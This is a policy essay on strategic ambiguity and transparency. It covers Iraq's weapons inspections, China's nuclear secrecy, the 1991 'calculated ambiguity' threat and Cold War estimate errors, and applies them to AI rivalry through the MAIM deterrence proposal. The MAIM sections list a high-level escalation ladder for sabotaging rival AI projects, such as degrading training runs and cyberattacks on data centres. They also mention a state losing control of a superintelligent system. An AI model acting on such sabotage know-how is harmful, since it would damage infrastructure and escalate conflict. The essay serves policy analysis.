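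The inspectors tried to account for every rocket and warhead, but they could never fully count the weapons that Iraq had burned, blown up or buried. Iraqi officials later explained that they had feared an attack if they admitted to weapons nobody had known about. Iraq had given up the weapons, but it had also lost much of its ability to prove it.

By October 1991 the CIA had concluded that Iraq was hiding things mainly to keep its options open, less because it feared exposing past misdeeds. Braut-Hegghammer thinks this judgement was sensible at the time, but American officials never seriously reconsidered it. The following year UN inspectors privately told Washington and London that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that the remaining work was essentially accounting. They even suggested that Iraq might be reluctant to look disarmed in front of Iran.

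Iraq's later admissions made its position worse. In July 1995 it admitted to producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. Kamel fled to Jordan that August, and the government, afraid of what he would reveal, handed over hidden weapons documents that it pretended to have found at his chicken farm. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as though someone had thrown dirt over them to make them look old. The documents were genuine, but according to *Regime Strategic Intent*, they convinced the inspectors that Iraq had deceived them, and the inspections became more aggressive.

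Iraq stopped cooperating with weapons inspectors in 1998, and they left shortly before American and British air strikes. They returned in November 2002, when Iraq was under threat of war, and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. Saddam had told senior officials to cooperate completely. The United States and its allies invaded anyway in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence of stocks of banned weapons, though it couldn't rule out small leftovers of no military significance.

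### How far Saddam chose the doubt

The best evidence that Saddam wanted uncertainty is about Iran. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, and Saddam believed chemical weapons had saved his government. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, he thought the UN's inconclusive findings "gave pause to Iran" and worried inspections would expose Iraq's weakness. Baliga and Sjöström also cite a 2006 account by Woods, Lacey and Williamson, in which Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons but refused to remove all doubt because he thought that would encourage his enemies to attack.

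This is weaker evidence of a deliberate policy than it first appears. Ali Hassan al-Majid, one of Saddam's closest advisers, told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam wanted to avoid looking weak but "never discussed using deception as a policy". The group relied heavily on interviews with prisoners, many of whom expected to face trial and had reasons to blame others. It also found that Iraqi leaders between 1998 and 2003 saw Iran more as a long-term danger than an imminent one. Deterring Iran was a benefit of doubt, but it would have been a poor reason to risk an American invasion. For much of the period, Saddam believed that fear of casualties would keep the Americans from invading, so he did not think he was taking that risk.

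*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) offers a different explanation. Iraq's leaders had to decide how much to reveal. Each further admission exposed an earlier lie and made an end to sanctions unlikely, but continued denial also blocked it. Kamel argued in 1995 that admitting to biological weapons would reopen every other file, because Iraq had hidden them in its chemical weapons accounts. His colleague Tariq Aziz thought that Iraq had already admitted everything else and might as well admit this too. As a compromise between the two, Iraq claimed that it had made biological agents but no weapons, which nobody believed.

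Iraqi officials also had trouble getting their own staff to cooperate. Braut-Hegghammer found that senior officials spent hours pleading with subordinates to obey the order and warned them that the alternative was war. Some people hid valuable documents such as centrifuge designs, even in their gardens, either to profit from them or to wait for a new government. Before the 2002 inspections, Iraqi officials had instructions not to mention nerve gas in any communication. Iraq had none, but inspectors read such precautions as an attempt to hide evidence.

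A plan from early 2002 is especially hard to reconcile with deliberate ambiguity. Officials considered publishing Iraq's old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. In the records Braut-Hegghammer read, they objected that publication could spread weapons knowledge in breach of treaties, expose former suppliers and reveal details of Iraq's missiles. They raised security only in connection with the missiles. If the government had been relying on doubt to deter Iran, someone would probably have said so, although Saddam may not have told these officials.

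Iraq is only partly a case of chosen ambiguity. In 1991 its leaders concealed weapons they had, which is ordinary secrecy. From the mid-1990s they mostly tried to end the doubt and did it badly, though Saddam probably saw some advantage in Iran's uncertainty. Baliga and Sjöström use Iraq as an opening example of deliberate ambiguity, but in their model the small power can settle the question at any time by admitting perfect inspectors. Iraq could admit inspectors, but it had already destroyed much of the evidence they needed.

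### One uncertainty, several audiences

Doubt about Saddam's arsenal may have deterred Iran, which had suffered Iraqi chemical attacks and could imagine more, but it did not deter the United States. Writing on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that Washington invaded mainly to prevent a suspected nuclear programme from shifting the balance of power towards Iraq. On their account, the United States belongs in the right-hand column of the table, among attackers that fear a rival's growth.

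A reply on Duck of Minerva objects that it is still unclear why Saddam could not show that he had no active programmes. Braut-Hegghammer's records answer much of that objection. Another contributor there suggests that inspections can help even without proving that a country is disarmed. Inspectors make the cheapest places to build weapons unusable, so cheating costs more and a promise not to arm becomes easier to believe. In Baliga and Sjöström's terms, this would raise κ, possibly far enough that the small power would stay unarmed even if it could hide nothing. The inspectors in their model only reveal what is there. If inspections also obstruct a weapons programme, disclosure is less likely to have the perverse effect of increasing arming.

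Saddam's own generals were a third audience. He had hinted to them that he had something in reserve, and their morale fell sharply when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. His minister of military industrialisation began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something, because he could not see why President Bush would threaten Iraq so openly without irrefutable information.

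A government whose enemies have different fears might try to reassure one of them privately. But if Iraq had persuaded Washington that it was harmless, it would have benefited only if Washington lifted the sanctions or called off the war. Iran would have noticed either one and could have guessed the reason.

### China's argument for staying vague

China has used doubt about its nuclear weapons more deliberately. It tested its first bomb in 1964 and has never hidden that it is a nuclear power, but it does not publish how many warheads it has or where it keeps them. For decades it had a few hundred at most, while the United States had thousands. Chinese strategists argue that equal openness would therefore be more dangerous for China. The United States can announce the size of its huge arsenal without making it vulnerable, but China would be telling a stronger enemy how many weapons it would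 need to destroy.

The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang argued in 2013 that China's deterrent had relied on an attacker's uncertainty about whether it could destroy every Chinese missile in a first strike. A hypothetical example shows why this might work. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each missile it has located has about a 36 per cent chance of destroying all 20 of them. If it can't rule out five more it hasn't found, it can't reliably calculate its chance of escaping retaliation. Chinese officials say that intentions matter more than numbers, and point to China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

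Critics have several objections:

- China could publish its total without revealing locations. This is a good objection, but not a complete one, since an attacker that had found 20 missiles would still like to know whether China owned 20 or 25.
- A rival can't check a promise about first use, so it will look at weapons instead.
- Doubt can inflate a rival's estimates. In 2011 a project at Georgetown University suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 warheads in its tunnels, more than ten times the usual estimate.
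- Secrecy is becoming less effective. In 2021 researchers using commercial satellite images found more than 200 new missile silos under construction in China's deserts.

The argument also depends on the force being small. The American defence department estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and above 600 by 2024. A force of that size needs less secrecy to survive, especially if it has mobile missiles and submarines. American planners have also become more worried about how far China's arsenal will grow. Vagueness made more sense for China when the main danger was that an enemy would think it could destroy all of China's missiles.

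### When a follower in AI should hide

A follower, meaning a state that is behind in the AI race, gains by hiding its weakness when the leader would exploit that weakness but fears retaliation. For example, a leader that knows a follower's AI systems are poor at breaking into foreign networks may feel free to attack the follower's networks, but may hold back if it suspects the follower has better systems in reserve.

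Hiding weakness is a mistake when the leader mainly fears the follower's growth. The follower would do better to prove that it is far behind, giving the leader less reason to sabotage its data centres or cut off its supply of chips. Proving this may be as difficult as it was for Iraq, since showing inspectors a mediocre model doesn't rule out a better one elsewhere. If the follower has already lied about its computing power, a new disclosure may only make the inspectors wonder what else it has hidden.

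Hiding strength makes the most sense while a project looks threatening but can't yet protect the state that owns it. A follower that depends on foreign chips and a few large data centres is in that position. Once it has systems that can defend its networks or retaliate, and enough computing to keep running them after an attack, revealing some of that strength may deter the leader. A model's weights are easy to copy and store in several places, but the data centres needed to run them at scale are much harder to replace.

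Baliga and Sjöström's result that doubt can replace arming probably doesn't apply well to AI. In their model, crazy governments always start a weapons programme, partly because they value weapons even in peacetime. Almost every government values the peacetime uses of advanced AI, from medicine to software, so a follower would have strong reasons to build it even if nobody threatened an attack. Doubt might still protect the follower, but the follower would be unlikely to stop building AI because of it.

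The follower's military rival is also not the only audience for its claims. A Chinese company that releases an impressive model may win customers and investors, but it may also lead some American officials to conclude that restrictions on chip exports have failed, and others that they need tightening. The company can't show its customers a strong product and also convince those officials that it is weak. As long as a follower depends on imported chips, it probably gains more by hiding its strongest systems than by exaggerating them, but its companies will often have commercial reasons to do the opposite.

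## Vague threats and visible capabilities

Israel, Iraq and China all left rivals unsure about some aspect of their weapons. A state can also practise calculated ambiguity, staying deliberately vague about how it would respond to an act, even when rivals know what weapons it has.

The standard example is American policy on chemical and biological attacks. In 1996 William Perry, the defence secretary, would not say how the United States would answer a chemical attack but promised a "devastating" response. His successor, William Cohen, said that doubt about nuclear retaliation kept adversaries "unsure of what our response would be". Sagan (2000) quotes both men in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*. No adversary doubted that the United States had nuclear weapons. According to Mazzone (2025), every official review of American nuclear policy since 1994 has kept this vagueness.

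Threats can be vague about different things. Perry made clear which act was forbidden and that punishment was certain, and left open only the means. American policy on Taiwan leaves open whether the United States would fight at all, although China can count American ships and aircraft. A state can also leave open exactly which act would provoke it, and most of the argument about AI concerns this kind of vagueness.

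### The warning to Iraq in January 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United States assembled a coalition to drive it out. Iraq had large stocks of chemical weapons and had often used them against Iran. At Camp David that December, President George H. W. Bush and his advisers discussed what to do if Iraq used them again. Sagan recounts from their memoirs that nobody proposed using nuclear weapons, and that Bush ruled them out even as retaliation for a chemical or biological attack. Bush thought a threat to remove Saddam Hussein's government would deter Iraq better. The Americans saw no reason to tell Iraq that Bush had ruled out nuclear retaliation.

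US Secretary of State James Baker met Iraqi Foreign Minister Tariq Aziz in Geneva on 9 January 1991. Baker said that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the American people would demand vengeance, and the United States had the means to exact it. He never mentioned nuclear weapons, but he later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the United States might use them. He threatened much more explicitly that the United States would go on to eliminate the Iraqi regime.

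Baker also brought a letter from Bush to Saddam, released in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter* (Fitzwater, 1991). Bush wrote that he wanted to "eliminate any uncertainty or ambiguity" about what the United States was prepared to do. He warned of a "terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons, destroying Kuwait's oil fields or supporting terrorism against the coalition, but did not say what the price was. Aziz refused to deliver the letter.

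Other American officials found it hard to stay vague. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition's forces, had privately proposed telling Iraq outright that the United States would answer a chemical attack with a nuclear one. The Marine commander in the region told reporters that the response would be "something terrible", and later admitted that he had made this up. Vice President Dan Quayle instead weakened the threat by saying he couldn't imagine Bush using nuclear weapons, then quickly added that one never rules out any option.

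Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons in the war. Baker credited the policy, which he named "calculated ambiguity", and many American officials came to agree with him. Some Iraqi testimony supports this view. Wafic al-Samarrai, who had run Iraq's military intelligence, said Saddam had been convinced the Americans would retaliate with nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials told United Nations inspectors much the same in 1995.

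Sagan gives three reasons for distrusting these accounts. Iraq could win sympathy by presenting itself as a victim of nuclear threats. Saddam could also tell his commanders that he had held back to spare Iraqis a nuclear attack, which was more honourable than saying he feared for his own position. And Iraq went ahead with two of the three things Bush had forbidden, setting fire to Kuwait's oil fields and ordering terrorist attacks on American targets.

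Recordings captured after the 2003 invasion weaken the case further. *Why Saddam never used chemical arms* (Buch and Sagan, 2013) describes a meeting days after Baker's warning at which Saddam ordered chemical and biological warheads made ready for use against Riyadh, Jeddah and "all the Israeli cities". He meant to use them only in case of "a great necessity". Buch and Sagan read this as a plan to deter the Americans from marching on Baghdad or using such weapons themselves. The Americans stopped short of Baghdad, and Saddam concluded that his deterrent had worked.

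What Saddam expected to happen if he complied also matters. David Palkki, who helped run an American archive of the Iraqi records, reports in The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010) that Saddam thought the United States might use nuclear weapons over Kuwait whatever he did, and that he rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad. Saddam had also believed since the late 1970s that Washington wanted to overthrow him.

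Arithmetic shows why this weakens the threat. On Sagan's account, a threat deters when the harm from the punishment, C, multiplied by the probability the attacker assigns to it, p, exceeds the gain from attacking, G. Certain punishment would therefore deter better than uncertain punishment. But the rule assumes that holding back is safe. If the attacker sees some chance, q, of suffering the same punishment anyway, the threat deters only when (p − q)C exceeds G. Suppose that G is 10 and C is 100. If q is zero, the threat deters when p is above 10 per cent. If q is 25 per cent, p must be above 35 per cent. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, likewise argues that deterrence needs some reassurance that the side that complies won't be punished regardless.

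Palkki thinks deterrence succeeded in 1991, but for several reasons at once. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, tested a range of explanations for why Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons against Israel and found that American and Israeli threats played only a minimal role. The vague nuclear threat may have contributed, but the evidence is too weak to support a general policy.

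### The commitment trap

Sagan's main objection would hold even if the threat had worked. He lists five things that make a threat believable: the interests at stake, the likely harm from counter-retaliation, the leader's general reputation, the legitimacy of the response, and the damage to the leader's reputation from backing down. An adversary can estimate the first four in advance, and it knows that leaders bluff, so a new threat shouldn't change those estimates much. Only the fifth changes when a president makes a threat, so the threat adds deterrence by making it more damaging to his reputation not to follow through. If the enemy attacks anyway, the president is more likely to use nuclear weapons than if he had said nothing, which Sagan calls the commitment trap.

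His best historical example is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba, and that the United States "would act" if Cuba became able to attack it. After the United States found the missiles in October, he told his advisers that he should have said "we don't care", but that doing nothing after the warning would increase the risks.

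Sagan adds that large governments are bad at being vague. In 1996 a Pentagon official named a particular nuclear bomb as the "weapon of choice" against a suspected Libyan chemical plant, and the outcry forced the Pentagon to announce that it was not considering nuclear weapons there. Two years later the general in charge of American nuclear forces told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction. Adversaries also now know from the Gulf War memoirs that Bush was bluffing, so a later president who wants to be believed may have to be more explicit.

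A vague threat can also accidentally cause an attack. Iraqi officials said that a special missile unit had authority to fire chemical and biological warheads if nuclear weapons destroyed Baghdad. On 28 January 1991 American aircraft hit an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet Union and Israel asked Washington whether it had been nuclear. An Iraqi missile officer might have wondered the same thing. The more a government hints at nuclear use, the more likely such an officer is to assume that a large explosion is nuclear.

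Sagan would replace the policy with an open promise of devastating conventional retaliation, and he still wants to replace it in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023). He accepts that this would give up some deterrence. Defenders of the nuclear threat say the United States needs it because the country has renounced chemical and biological weapons and can't retaliate in kind.

The Arms Control Center quotes the most direct reply, from an analyst named Tertrais. He questions how calculated ambiguity could create a trap, since its whole point is to avoid promising a nuclear response. He also doubts that any president would make such a grave decision for the sake of reputation. Sagan had already answered the first point by arguing that an adversary has little reason to take a threat seriously if it creates no obligation.

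Both are partly right, as Kennedy's case shows. He felt bound to do something because he had promised to act. But he had not said what he would do, so he could choose a naval blockade even though his staff had already drafted a speech announcing an air strike. Similarly, Bush could have responded to a chemical attack by overthrowing Saddam and still said that he had kept his word. A leader who is vague about the means is probably less trapped by the threat, provided that generals and spokesmen don't fill in the details.

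### Deterring a superintelligence project

The best-known attempt to apply deterrence to AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, named it after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. Their argument has five steps:

1. One state may be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It could get there through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. The example they give is 10,000 copies of an expert AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of it would take a year.
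2. That state might gain a "strategic monopoly". It might, for instance, find every rival submarine and mobile missile launcher, or build defences that stop every missile, so that nuclear weapons no longer deterred it.
3. Its rivals are in danger even if it fails, because it may lose control of the system.
4. They will therefore disable the project before it succeeds. They can do so because advanced AI needs huge data centres, which are vulnerable to missiles, hackers and disloyal staff. Burying a data centre would make it take three to five times as long to build and still wouldn't keep out hackers or insiders.
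5. Each state expects this and does not try for a monopoly.

The possible attacks form an escalation ladder, from the least to the most severe:

1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings
2. Covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run or making chips fail more often
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
4. Physical attacks on the same targets
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI

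Hendrycks and colleagues think something like this already exists by default, but states have to maintain it. They want governments to explain the escalation ladder to one another, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also propose building data centres far from cities and having states agree not to fortify them, since even rumours of fortification could alarm a rival.

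They also call for transparency into data centres, so that a state can tell whether a facility is part of a bid for dominance or only runs chatbots for customers. They think the state can use the threat of sabotage as leverage to demand inspections. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed observation flights over their territory. More speculatively, they suggest AI inspectors, a software version of the trusted devices for inspecting warheads, that would examine code on site and report only whether the facility was building a dangerous new model.

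Under MAIM, a state attacks preventively, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003, rather than retaliating after an attack, as it would under mutual assured destruction. Doubt about a rival's progress therefore makes sabotage more tempting.

### Whether sabotage needs a red line

A red line is a threshold that a state threatens to punish a rival for crossing. Several critics argue that MAIM has no usable one. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that AI capability builds up gradually, unlike a nuclear strike, which is a discrete event. The United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs a little at a time without China ever seeing an obvious moment to intervene. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be good enough to justify starting a war. He and two colleagues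 at RAND, an American research organisation, had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Lonergan adds that a state can't clearly threaten punishment for a capability it can neither define nor reliably detect.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that precise red lines are only one way to shape a rival's sense of risk, and that ambiguity can be an asset. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also constrain people with words as loose as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague to be useful, and give "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an example.

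They do name one line, the intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation by itself. They think disruption would clearly be warranted if a rival state were running one. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that such a process might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months to years, and that states could agree on earlier lines if they could verify them. If talks failed, a state could use a small act of sabotage to show a rival that it had gone too far.

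The power-grid example has the same weakness as the Gulf War. The grid is still working, but that doesn't show that the threat deterred anyone from attacking it. Delaney offers a better example. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a member shot it down, and Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja, but only NATO's reaction is in doubt, since its radar shows where the aircraft is and how fast it is flying.

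Fully automated research is much harder to see. Suppose AI systems do 80 per cent of a laboratory's research one year and 95 per cent the next, while a few people still approve the results. It would be hard to say in which month the research began to count as fully automated, even with access to the laboratory's records. Satellite images of the data centre would look much the same throughout.

Governments could fall into Sagan's trap here too. A leader who has hinted at sabotage may feel obliged to carry it out. This is less dangerous than with nuclear weapons because the escalation ladder has lower rungs, so a leader could follow through on a vague threat with a minor cyberattack. But if the project continued anyway, the leader would face pressure to escalate.

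### False alarms and missed breakthroughs

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), accepts much of the case for MAIM but doubts that the United States and China can see each other's progress well enough to make it work. He gives four reasons:

- **Poor proxies.** A rival can watch chips, computing power and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, model designs and uses of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in this way in January 2025.
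- **Sudden progress.** A laboratory might make and use a breakthrough before foreign intelligence had understood it.
- **Dispersed development.** At least a dozen American laboratories were building advanced models when Arnold wrote, some of them across several sites, and a spy service would have to follow them all.
- **Spying that escalates.** The access that lets a spy measure a rival's progress also lets the spy steal its methods. Each side will therefore tighten its secrecy, and may spread false information to look further behind than it is.

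Poor observation can lead to false alarms and missed breakthroughs. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing for superintelligence, when it is really preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or they might overlook a powerful new kind of model until it's too late to respond.

A state can't easily reduce missed threats and false alarms at once. Suppose analysts assess 200 projects, of which 10 are real bids for dominance. If they flag 90 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the harmless projects, they will raise 9 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so about two in three alarms will be false. If they demand stronger evidence, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real bids.

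Whether a state should act on an alarm depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If ignoring a real bid is nine times as bad as attacking a harmless project, a state trying to minimise expected harm should attack whenever it thinks the chance of a real bid is above 10 per cent. Each flagged project in the example has about a 32 per cent chance of being real, so the state would attack all 28, knowing that most were probably harmless. If inspections cut the rate of false flags from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, it would flag only about two harmless projects along with the nine real ones. These numbers are invented, but a careful government could end up attacking mostly harmless projects for the same reason, and inspections could prevent many of those attacks.

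Arnold also worries that each side may expect to be attacked once it looks close to success, and so decide to attack first. A government might do this even if it had no interest in dominance, because it couldn't prove that to its rival.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that any race for superintelligence carries these dangers. They argue that intelligence agencies would spy on foreign laboratories and prepare cyberattacks against them even if no one had written about MAIM. They present their proposals for agreed escalation ladders, talks and verification as ways to make the existing danger more manageable.

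This answers the charge that MAIM created the problem, but it does less to show that MAIM is the best way to manage it. A government that officially plans to sabotage its rivals will probably build more tools for sabotage, train people to use them and interpret ambiguous evidence with sabotage in mind. Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite, a formal American and Chinese commitment not to attack each other's AI projects, backed by better intelligence and by systems that could survive an attack. He can rely on such a commitment because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, with no single moment at which a state could win everything. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about a sudden leap, that commitment would be much harder to trust.

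### What each side has to see

Both plans need good information about the rival, but Mazarr also wants states to hide and disperse parts of their AI infrastructure, which would leave rivals with less information. MAIM can't work if states hide much, because a rival can't tell a hidden project from a secret bid for dominance and has every reason to treat it as one.

A state following MAIM could still be vague about its threats. It might refuse to say whether it would respond to a given training run with a protest, a cyberattack or a missile, or exactly how much automated research it would accept. Its rival has to believe it can carry out sabotage, though the state can keep secret which software flaws it would exploit, since the rival would otherwise repair them. But each state has to be able to see roughly what the other's AI projects are doing.

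Governments can make vague threats while keeping their capabilities visible. The United States did this in 1991, when Saddam Hussein knew what weapons it had but had to guess what President George H. W. Bush would do. That precedent does not support hiding how capable a country's AI is.

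## Why secrecy can lead rivals to assume the worst

A state that hides how capable its AI is leaves its rivals to guess. Supporters of verified transparency think the guesses will be frightening and that rivals will act on them. The Cold War offers a well-documented test of this view. Twice in the 1950s, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to build far more long-range weapons than it did.

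### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. The standard account is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis. One of his examples is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to protect its shipping, but a fleet that strong could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy too, Britain objected that it could only be a weapon of attack.

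Jervis explains the logic with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone would prefer the stag, yet a hunter who expects a companion to leave will leave too. Some invented payoffs show how much trust this takes. Suppose two states each get 10 if both refrain from arming and 4 if both arm. A state that arms alone gets 8, and one that refrains alone gets 0. Refraining then pays only if a state is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If being caught unarmed is worth −20 instead of 0, it has to be more than 92 per cent sure. Jervis thinks this fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. The fear could be very strong with AI, because some governments may believe that a rival with a big enough lead would keep it for good.

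The spiral can start even if neither side wants a war. A government that knows its own weapons are defensive tends to assume that its rival knows this too. When the rival arms in response, the government concludes that the rival is planning an attack. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told a Senate committee that the NATO treaty was aimed only at aggressors. He said that any country that felt threatened should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them, and by that reasoning a Soviet complaint about NATO was evidence of guilt.

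In Jervis's account, two things decide how bad the dilemma gets. One is the offence–defence balance, meaning whether it is easier to attack or to defend. If a dollar of defence cancels more than a dollar of attack, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the race dies down. If the side that strikes first usually wins, a crisis can turn into a war that nobody planned. The other is whether outsiders can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. A line of forts can't occupy a neighbour's territory, so building one alarms the neighbour much less than building tanks. Jervis combines the two into four possible worlds:

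| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can't tell offensive arms from defensive ones** | The most dangerous world. Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and may have to strike first. | The dilemma exists, but peaceful states can usually manage it. Most of history looks like this. |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states can recognise one another and get some warning. | The safest world. |

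Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous situation Jervis describes, mainly because governments misunderstood their own weapons. They expected the attacker to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave the defender an enormous advantage. Jervis argues that if governments had known this, each army could have rushed to its own trenches without giving the others more reason to attack. Counting a rival's guns more accurately would not have corrected this mistake.

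AI probably makes it hard to tell offensive preparations from defensive ones, because the same model can often serve both purposes. Nobody knows yet whether it will give the advantage to offence or defence. According to Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, no state can now predict which weapons and countermeasures AI will make possible. Inspecting a rival's data centres wouldn't answer that question, because the rival doesn't know either.

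The dilemma can also arise without secrecy, because a state may see exactly what its rival has and still not know what the rival will do with it. Secrecy adds a second doubt, about what the rival has, which verification can remove.

### A premise that is easy to miss

The argument for verified transparency is that rivals who cannot see a state's programme assume the worst and race to match what they imagine, but would believe a less alarming fact if they could check it. In a security dilemma, the state then sees them racing and responds in turn. The argument also depends on rivals slowing down once they learn that they overestimated the state. This doesn't follow from the other premises, because a rival may have several reasons for racing, and correcting its estimate removes only one of them.

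### Seven hundred bombers

At an air display in 1955, the Soviet Union apparently flew the same ten heavy bombers around the reviewing stand in different formations. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history published with many of the original estimates, recounts that the ten bombers looked like at least 20. By the usual rules of thumb, 20 in the air meant up to 40 in service. The new bomber, which Western analysts called the Bison, seemed nearly as good as the American B-52.

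In March 1956 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bison and 35 Bear heavy bombers. They expected it to have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. By the spring of 1958 they estimated a combined total of 100 to 125 and thought that production of the existing Bison had virtually stopped. Soviet factories ultimately built fewer than 100 Bisons.

The analysts of 1956 acknowledged that their evidence was incomplete and that they had also reasoned from what Soviet leaders would probably think they needed. They judged that those leaders would want many long-range bombers, because guided missiles would not be good enough to replace them before 1959. The analysts expected the Soviet Union to build up its bomber force in roughly the order that the United States had, which was not quite a worst-case assumption. Soviet leaders decided to concentrate on missiles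 instead.

The forecast prompted Congress in 1956 to give the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had asked for, largely to build more B-52s. Better analysis, helped by the first photographs from the U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, brought the estimates down over the next two years.

### Four missile launchers

The mistake about missiles was bigger, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged it. In April 1956 he announced that the Soviet Union would soon be the first country with an intercontinental ballistic missile. The official news agency reported a successful test in August 1957. In February 1959 Khrushchev said his country had "organized the mass production" of ballistic missiles, and in November he claimed one factory had made more than 250 in a year.

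American estimates changed as follows:

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| March 1957 | First ones ready for use in 1960 or 1961 |
| December 1957 | Up to 10 at some point between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and possibly 500 two or three years later |
| 1958 | 10 during 1959, and possibly 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| 1960 | Forecasts for mid-1961: 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA), 200 (Air Force) |
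| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers, with the Air Force dissenting at about 50 |

The 1958 analysts explained in a footnote that they had picked the figures of 100 and 500 arbitrarily, to give some measure of how many missiles Soviet industry could produce and deploy, so the figures were not really forecasts. The analysts believed that Soviet leaders wanted a sizeable force as soon as possible, but admitted they had no direct evidence of preparations to build one. A hurried reader could easily have mistaken what the Soviet Union could do for what it was doing. This comes much closer to a worst-case assumption than the bomber forecast did.

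By 1960 the agencies disagreed widely. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the 1960 forecasts for mid-1963, which ranged from 200 missiles (Army and Navy) to 700 (Air Force). The Air Force operated America's own long-range bombers and land-based missiles, so it had the most to gain from a large Soviet threat. Poor information made the highest figures hard to refute, though it did not lead every American official to assume the worst.

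Spy flights might have settled the question sooner, but they stopped after Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960. Its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, had been due to photograph a suspected missile base at Plesetsk, the Soviet Union's only working base for intercontinental missiles. Within a year, the first Corona satellites made up for the loss by photographing the Soviet Union from orbit. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev's claims were a bluff meant to make Western planners assume that the Soviet Union was already very strong.

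According to a document published by the U.S. State Department, American agencies' estimates before September still ranged from "a few" Soviet launchers to 125. That month, all the agencies except the Air Force agreed on a much lower estimate of 10 to 25. The U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows that the agencies now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where such missiles were most likely to be. The CIA's history puts the true number of working launchers for the first Soviet intercontinental missile at four. Soviet leaders had chosen to wait for the next model because the first was so large and its fuel so awkward to handle.

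This episode is good evidence for most of the argument. Americans couldn't see what the Soviets had and overestimated it, Congress spent money because of that error, and reliable facts corrected it. But the Soviet government was boasting as well as hiding, and the estimates might have been lower if Khrushchev had said nothing. He also never offered to let anyone check. The United States found out for itself, so the episode shows how a state responds to reliable facts but shows very little about what happens when a rival volunteers them.

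Poor information also led to underestimates. In 1954 American analysts thought that a Soviet intercontinental missile might be ready by 1960 but most probably not before 1963, and the first four launchers were working by mid-1960. Even accurate information would have given some countries, such as West Germany, little reassurance. The evidence that led analysts to lower their estimate of the Soviet intercontinental force in September 1961 also confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO countries in Europe.

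### What the United States built after learning the truth

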